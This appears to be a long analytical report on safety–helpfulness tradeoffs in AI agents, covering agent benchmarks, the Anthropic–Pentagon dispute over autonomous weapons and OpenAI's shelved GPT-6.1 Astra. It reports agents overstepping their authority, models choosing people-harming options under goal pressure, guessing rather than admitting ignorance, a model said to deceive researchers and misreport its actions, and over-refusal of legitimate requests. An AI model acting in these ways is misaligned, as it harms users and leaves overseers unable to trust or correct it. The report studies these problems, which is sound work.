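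The tradeoff has a standard mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, propose it as a foundation for safer agents. At each step the agent is in a situation s and takes an action a, which produces some task value v and does some harm h. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The developer looks for the policy that will

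maximise E[v(s₁, a₁) + v(s₂, a₂) + … + v(sₙ, aₙ)]

subject to E[h(s₁, a₁) + h(s₂, a₂) + … + h(sₙ, aₙ)] ≤ d

E means the average over all possible outcomes, and d is the cap. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. The second line caps the expected loss over a whole task, so rare disasters still need a separate limit.

### The frontier

Suppose a company tries four versions of an agent on the same 1,000 refund requests. (The figures are invented.)

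| Version | Requests completed | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every request | 900 | 20 |
| Asks the customer when details are missing | 900 | 8 |
| Asks about missing details and passes large refunds to staff | 800 | 3 |
| Declines anything unusual | 700 | 5 |

An option is on the frontier if no other available option improves one number without making the other worse. Asking about missing details is on the frontier, and so is doing that and also passing large refunds to staff. Acting on every request is below it, because asking about missing details avoids 12 errors without losing any completed work. With a cap of ten errors, the company should ask about missing details, and with a cap of five it should also pass large refunds to staff.

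A system on the frontier can become safer only by completing fewer requests. Going from eight errors to three means completing 100 fewer requests, or 20 for each error avoided. A system below the frontier can become safer without this loss. An experiment can show that a system is below the frontier, but not that it is on it, because somebody may later find a better version.

### Harm to people and harm to furniture

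*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gives language models the role of a manager with a target to meet. Each of its 1,428 scenarios offers a choice between an option that meets the target but harms people and a safe option that performs worse. In one, the model runs a farm and can meet its target by a method that injures some workers. The scenarios add pressure by describing the harm as small and hard to trace, or by mentioning that competitors already do the same.

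Another 1,012 scenarios serve as a control. In these, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the benefit clearly outweighs the damage, so a sensible manager would choose that option. The control helps distinguish a model that protects people from one that avoids anything described as harmful.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two results, 2ab ÷ (a + b), which is low if either result is low.

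| Model | Released | Chose the option safe for people | Accepted damage to objects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 7% | 98% | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 21% | 97% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 44% | 97% | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 56% | 85% | 67 |
| GPT-5, high effort | August 2025 | 87% | 44% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 96% | 13% | 23 |

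The two measures come from different scenarios, so a model could score 100% on both by protecting people and sacrificing furniture. The table therefore doesn't show that a manager must either harm people or get little done, even though no model in it beats another on both measures. The models could also recognise the harm, since their answers matched people's judgements when Simhi and colleagues asked them directly which options were harmful. The researchers conclude that the models had the wrong priorities. A prompt that stressed the goal reduced some models' safe choices by ten percentage points or more.

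The combined score is a poor guide for high-stakes work because it counts harm to people and harm to furniture equally. It ranks GPT-4o far above Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-4o failed to choose the safe option more than 13 times as often when people could be harmed. If an organisation allowed harm in at most 5% of those scenarios, only Claude Sonnet 4 would qualify, even though its concern for furniture makes it less helpful.

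The test also forces a choice between two options and counts a refusal as wrong. An agent with limited autonomy could pass the decision to a person instead.

### Agents that may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a similar way out. They gave agents 144 tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks, which a language model simulated. In these tasks, the user means well but leaves out important information. In one, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access but doesn't provide enough detail to identify the right person.

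Each agent worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information to act safely. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Merely allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them when to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Since the averages had been 0.78 for safety and 1.00 for helpfulness, safety rose by about half and helpfulness fell by 3%. These are four of the 12 results:

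| Model | Released | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The others were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini, two larger Llama models and three Qwen3 set-ups, all released between July 2024 and June 2025.

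The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 is misleadingly small because it includes agents that ignored the instruction. Most of the open models quit fewer than 10% of tasks. The six commercial models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, or 8% of their original score. That is still a very good trade-off, and it suggests that these agents started well below the frontier. Agents lose little helpfulness when they quit tasks they would have done badly.

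However, the researchers used tasks designed to go wrong. On ordinary work, the same instruction could make an agent abandon many tasks it would have done well. Someone also has to finish what the agent leaves, as physicians do for the renewals that Utah's AI escalates. If each handover costs $5, an agent that quits 72% of its tasks adds an average of $3.60 per task, which the helpfulness score does not include.

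### Overstepping authority

An agent can complete a task and still do something its user never authorised. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of this. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, but the agent archives and deletes some itself.

For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what counts as success, and which actions would go beyond the instruction. The test environment doesn't block those actions, but the agent can always complete the task without them. The agent can also consult a simulated user, who refuses any proposal that goes beyond the instruction.

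The researchers tested four models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each ran at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. In about 75% of runs, the agent completed the task and stayed within its authority.

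Extra reasoning costs money but barely changed how often agents overstepped, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high. Consulting the user was more promising, as agents that did so before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences in model, program, effort and type of work, though this does not prove that asking caused it. The simulated user also never gets tired, unlike people who click through hundreds of approval prompts.

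In paired versions of the same task, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent will respect its limits more carefully when breaking them would do direct harm.

### Reliability

Staying within bounds is one part of being reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, also measured whether agents behave consistently, cope with changed conditions and can predict when they are likely to fail. The researchers tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5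 Flash. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and changed data formats.

Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a high score doesn't mean the agent is useful.

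Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Overall reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, so that an average cannot hide rare but catastrophic harm. They also argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it should not work alone.

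### Are more capable models safer?

In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI introduced the model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world. If intelligence and safety always improved together, developers could simply wait for better models before giving agents more autonomy.

Some results support this. In the quitting study, GPT-5 was both the safest and the most helpful model before it was given any instruction to quit. In the Princeton tests, each company's most capable models followed the rules best. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2024 to 2026 in 1,072 scenarios where a simulated person pushes the agent towards an unsafe action, such as closing a building permit while a fire inspection is pending. On average, agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash was much safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was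 safer than V3.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were unsafe in fewer than 10% of runs, while Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 80%.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found the opposite pattern. Their 648 tasks each have an authorised route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that goes beyond the agent's authority. They tested 13 models released from 2024 to 2026, including these five:

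| Model | Released | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 27% | 3% | 25% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2025 | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 2026 | 93% | 61% | 37% |

The last column shows what Dantas and colleagues call the safe success rate. If overstepping makes a result unacceptable, Ministral 3 14B is more useful than Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it completes fewer tasks. Llama 4 Maverick rarely oversteps, mainly because it gets little done.

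Most of the overstepping seems avoidable, since at least one model completed 86% of the tasks without it. Models usually overstepped by reading more data than the task needed. But a person checked 20 of the tasks and found the authorised route workable in only 70% of them, so the overstepping rates may be somewhat too high.

When Qwen3.6 35B had to write a plan before carrying it out, overstepping fell from 61% to 8%, but its safe success rate also fell, from 37% to about 21%. Llama 4 Maverick had no planning stage and did better on both measures than Qwen did with one.

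Claude Sonnet 4.6 is among the safest models in Jia and colleagues' test and among the worst in Cao and colleagues'. These results are compatible because the first test measures whether a model resists someone who demands a dangerous action, while the second measures whether it leaves useful records unread when nobody is pressuring it. Zhang and colleagues found no link between completing tasks and overstepping across their 24 set-ups. This evidence is limited because three of their four models completed about 95% of tasks, so capability varied little.

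Newer models seem better at following explicit rules and refusing obvious dangers, but not reliably better at doing only what the user asked. A developer should therefore not give an agent more autonomy just because it has moved to a more capable model.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An agent that escalates when it is unsure has to recognise its own uncertainty. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures something close to this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part.

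Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones equally and gives nothing for declining. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 50%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is L times the reward for a right one, the model should answer only when p is above L ÷ (1 + L). That threshold is 90% when L is 9 and 99% when L is 99. With no penalty, every guess is worth making, and Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed earlier tests for encouraging models to guess.

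Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed 51% of the time when it didn't know a fact, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy didn't fall, so this was another safety gain with no apparent loss of performance. GPT-5.6 Sol also overstepped least often in Zhang and colleagues' test, so a model can respect its user's limits fairly well and still guess almost every time it doesn't know a fact.

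In October the company removed the easiest questions, so later figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. On the new version, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is next at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate, answering 79% of questions correctly, and has a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. If the test deducted nine points for each wrong answer, the model would score 79 − 108 = −29, which is worse than the zero it would get by declining every question. It might decline more often if its instructions set that penalty.

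A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. Another limitation is that the test measures recall, whereas an agent can often look facts up.

Rabanser and colleagues found similarly uneven progress in agents. On average, newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better. But on the general tasks, they were no better than older models at telling which of their attempts had succeeded, and some of the latest were worse. Escalation depends on this ability to tell successes from failures. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases a person should check.

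### What simulated tests can predict

A simulation can compare two versions of an agent under the same conditions without putting anyone at risk. It can also reveal unexpected kinds of failure or show that an agent can complete a task safely. Its failure rates are much less informative about ordinary use, because researchers choose tasks that are likely to provoke failures. Suppose one real task in 50 resembles those in Zhang and colleagues' test, and the agent never oversteps in the others. A rate of 19.2% in the test would then correspond to about 0.4% in real use.

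The real violation rate could also be higher than a test suggests. Zhang and colleagues, like Cao and colleagues, count only the violations they listed in advance, so an agent passes if it oversteps in a way they didn't list. Zhang and colleagues also gave each run only five minutes, while deployed agents may run for hours. Jia and colleagues note that their simulation can't fully reproduce unreliable tools, ambiguous surroundings or the conflict between finishing a job and doing it safely.

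Developers also release new models faster than researchers test them. None of these studies of agents' behaviour included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the rates they found may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

An organisation therefore needs to test its own agent with its own tools and tasks. Like Reid and colleagues, Jia and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulated tool failures, then using test copies of real applications, and then a little monitored real work, with a person approving any consequential action.

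## Autonomous weapons: a developer's exclusion and the Pentagon's objection

An organisation that tests its own agent can decide what the agent may do, but the decision is harder when a customer wants to use a company's model for something the company considers unsafe. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

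### What Anthropic excluded, and why

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use allowed more than the commercial terms, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited autonomous killing and mass domestic surveillance.

In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, mainly because he considers today's AI too unreliable to run them. He supports partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and thinks fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He says that Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability and that the Pentagon did not accept.

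Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle, so his objection would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which he calls incompatible with democratic values.

In private, the two kinds of reason overlapped. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic also had a concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that dropping either limit would contradict its "deeply held values".

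Amodei's statement gives neither Claude's error rate nor the rate at which Anthropic would lift the exclusion. Caution is easy to defend without a precise figure because a mistaken strike can kill people, but the Pentagon could not tell what evidence would change the company's mind. The limits also existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

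### The Pentagon's case

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He later accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that those decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to technology executives. Because this argument is about authority, it would hold even if Anthropic were right about Claude's reliability. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but he does not think a company is therefore obliged to supply a product for every one of them.

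The Pentagon also made a security argument. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, the arrangement was unworkable, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's approval.

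Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. His concern has merit, because a model that refuses a legitimate request in combat could cause deaths. Claude had already refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although the agency was using the commercial version and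 Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

### What Pentagon policy requires

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported.

The Pentagon's written policy is less strict than that. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise that judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon that then selects and attacks targets by itself. Most weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

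If the Pentagon had no plans for the uses Anthropic excluded, it would have given up little in the short term by accepting the limits. But the Pentagon can change its plans and its directive without asking Congress, whereas a contract would bind it until both sides agreed to a change. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) suggests that the dispute could also rest on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's compromise text would have let officials disregard the safeguards "at will".

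### From ultimatum to two rulings

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

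Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Michael nevertheless emailed Amodei about a contract on 4 March, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts:

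| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views |
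| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the penalty | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its criticism, and that Hegseth had no power to ban contractors from unrelated dealings with the company.

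In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote off-switch did not change the majority's view, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever.

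The courts' findings about Anthropic's influence are compatible. Nobody at the company can change a deployed model during an operation, but the next version might refuse a request that the current one carries out. The Pentagon tests every new version before approving it, which should reveal common refusals but could miss rare ones. If 300 independent requests produced no refusals, the refusal rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, by the rule of three.

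The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer, since all of them shape their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

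On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal the California ruling.

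According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation, describing the potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the military's access to AI during an active conflict.

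### A proposal to keep generative AI out of weapons

Anthropic's exclusion allowed people to use Claude in planning military operations. Cummings argues for a much broader exclusion in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. She wants governments and other organisations to prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon, even as an aid to a human operator. She would extend the ban to every safety-critical system, which goes further than the cyber agencies' advice to keep language models out of safety decisions in industrial plants.

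She starts with the kinds of reasoning that a task requires. Keeping a drone level takes skill and photographing a set area takes following rules, and existing automation does both well. Situations that no rule covers require knowledge, and the most uncertain ones require expert judgment. Her example of a case that needs expert judgment is a factory that the United States bombed in Iraq in 1991. It had a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory, but the US said it made biological weapons. People still argue about whether it was a legitimate target.

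Cummings cites studies in which GPT-4 produced a successful plan in about 12% of attempts and a correct route in 10.3%. Other studies found that language models invented material in 28.6% of references for scientific reviews and 58% of answers to legal questions. Models still invented material when given documents to consult, at a rate of 27.6% in one study of news summaries.

She also draws on self-driving cars, because no public data exist on generative AI in weapons. Failures to detect an object account for about 10% of the crashes in US federal data. About twice as many happen because a car brakes for an object that isn't there and another vehicle hits it from behind.

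In her view, human supervision would not make generative AI safe enough. False information can overwhelm operators under time pressure, and they may then follow the system's recommendations without question. The study of Claude Code's approval prompts supports this concern, although its testers were reviewing software commands.

Cummings sets two conditions for lifting the ban:

- Researchers must be able to predict when a model is likely to hallucinate and how serious the error will be. She calls for a national research programme to make this possible.
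- Engineers must develop a way to test and certify such systems, including physical test ranges where the systems can meet realistic conditions without endangering the public.

Her figures are now weak evidence about what models can do, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the models of late 2026 plan and reason far better. Her demand for predictable errors is less dated, since Rabanser and colleagues found that on general tasks, newer agents were no better at identifying which of their attempts had succeeded. But like Anthropic, she does not say how accurate a model would have to be.

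### Speed, human error and the need for practice

One reply is that some attacks can happen too fast for people to defend against. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second reaches a ship 15 kilometres away in 50 seconds, and a crew facing dozens of missiles or drones cannot assess each one. OpenAI and the defence company Anduril announced a partnership in December 2024 to respond to aerial threats in real time. Speed is a strong argument for automation but a weaker one for generative AI, because Navy ships have carried guns that can automatically track and fire at incoming missiles since the 1980s, without a language model. Supporters would need to show that generative AI does better than these systems, for instance at telling an attacking drone from a civilian aircraft, and does so in time.

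People also make terrible mistakes in war, because they are tired, frightened or misinformed. If an AI system made fewer, a ban would lead to more deaths. But the comparison has to cover the number of attacks as well as the error rate. Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that human crews hit the wrong target in 1% of strikes and an AI system in 0.5%. In 1,000 strikes, the crews would make ten errors. If the AI system made attacks so quick and cheap that a military carried out 3,000, there would be 15 errors.

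Nobody has published the evidence for such a comparison, and it would be hard to collect because testers need to know the right answer in each case. In war they may never find out, as the argument over the Iraqi factory shows.

In another objection to her own proposal, Cummings doubts that simulation alone could make a generative system ready for combat. Engineers learned how often self-driving cars brake for imaginary objects only after the cars were on public roads. Her test ranges are meant to provide that kind of experience. They would be expensive, but it is much better to discover a new kind of failure there than on a battlefield.

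### What governments agreed in Geneva

A state can bind every developer and user under its jurisdiction, and a treaty could do the same across borders. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The conference was on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.

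The governments decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" rather than negotiate a treaty. Magnus Løvold, a commentator at the conference, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, which weapons it will cover and how much human control it will require. Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on the last two points either. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But a single country can block one because decisions require consensus, and The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) names the United States and Russia among the reluctant countries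 that have the technology. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to their opposition.

### Who should set the exclusion?

Both sides accept that Anthropic may decline to sell and that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, but they disagree about whether the government may also penalise a supplier for its terms. At the appeals hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

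A developer's exclusion covers only its own product. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. Anthropic's refusal may therefore only lead the military to use a different model for the same purposes.

Each side also has knowledge the other lacks, Anthropic about how Claude fails and the Pentagon about the operation. The Pentagon answers to elected officials, but the civilians whom a mistaken strike would kill have no say in the contract, and many cannot vote in American elections.

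Anthropic and the Pentagon could settle their dispute over reliability by agreeing in advance on a set of realistic tests, an acceptable error rate and an independent body to run the tests. Anthropic would then have to drop its objection about reliability if Claude passed. Tests cannot settle whether the government should conduct mass surveillance of its own citizens. Amodei says such surveillance is legal only where the law has not kept up with AI, which is a good reason for Congress to decide the matter. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal is one of the few limits available, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusing much riskier.

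## OpenAI's shelved model: the tradeoff at release

Developers also have to decide when a model is safe enough to release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend and respects the limits they set.

### What OpenAI said and what the Journal reported

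The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

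According to the Journal's harsher account, summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and OpenAI gave up that benefit by shelving it.

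A false report may be a mistake rather than deception, since an agent can lose track of what it did during a long task. But Ray attributes the finding of high levels of deception to Jain as well, so the company may not dispute the Journal's use of the word "deception". Either way, false reports would mislead a person who supervises an agent by reading them.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The two may have been related. An agent that keeps going for longer has more chances to overstep, so it will overstep in more tasks even if it behaves no worse at each step.

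### What is known of the tests

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company tests models on fixed sets of tasks, monitors them during training and internal use, and runs audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore lost some of that improvement, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

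In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Jain's comparison also doesn't show whether the bar was a fixed standard or the predecessor's score. A predecessor's score is a weak bar because each model in a series can be slightly safer than the last and still be too dangerous. It can also be too strict if the last model was very safe.

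In November OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz covered in his newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI's rules require the company to judge a model and its safeguards good enough before releasing it. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. A higher score for GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two evaluations would therefore be weaker evidence than a good score on new ones.

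### From training to release

OpenAI set out its requirements on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model passes through three stages:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
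| Public release | Customers' tasks | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards to move to the next stage. Before internal use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Monitoring is easier if a model writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning. OpenAI also replays employees' recorded coding sessions to see how the new model tends to behave.

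Before public release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes the results in a "system card". Outside testers also examine the most capable models, and OpenAI staff review the alerts from internal use.

These reviews work alongside OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which concerns what a model can do. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk before release. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also do so during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

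OpenAI can release a model even after it meets a capability threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had met the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it in September with extra safeguards. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour, and safeguards against hackers do little to stop an agent from exceeding a well-meaning user's instructions.

Anthropic also uses capability thresholds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached a threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons, as Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity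 or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. Both companies use limited access as an alternative to withholding a model.

### What the requirements cost

OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in one form of training for the latest model it planned to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated an incident. The two pauses of known length lasted about three and a half weeks in total.

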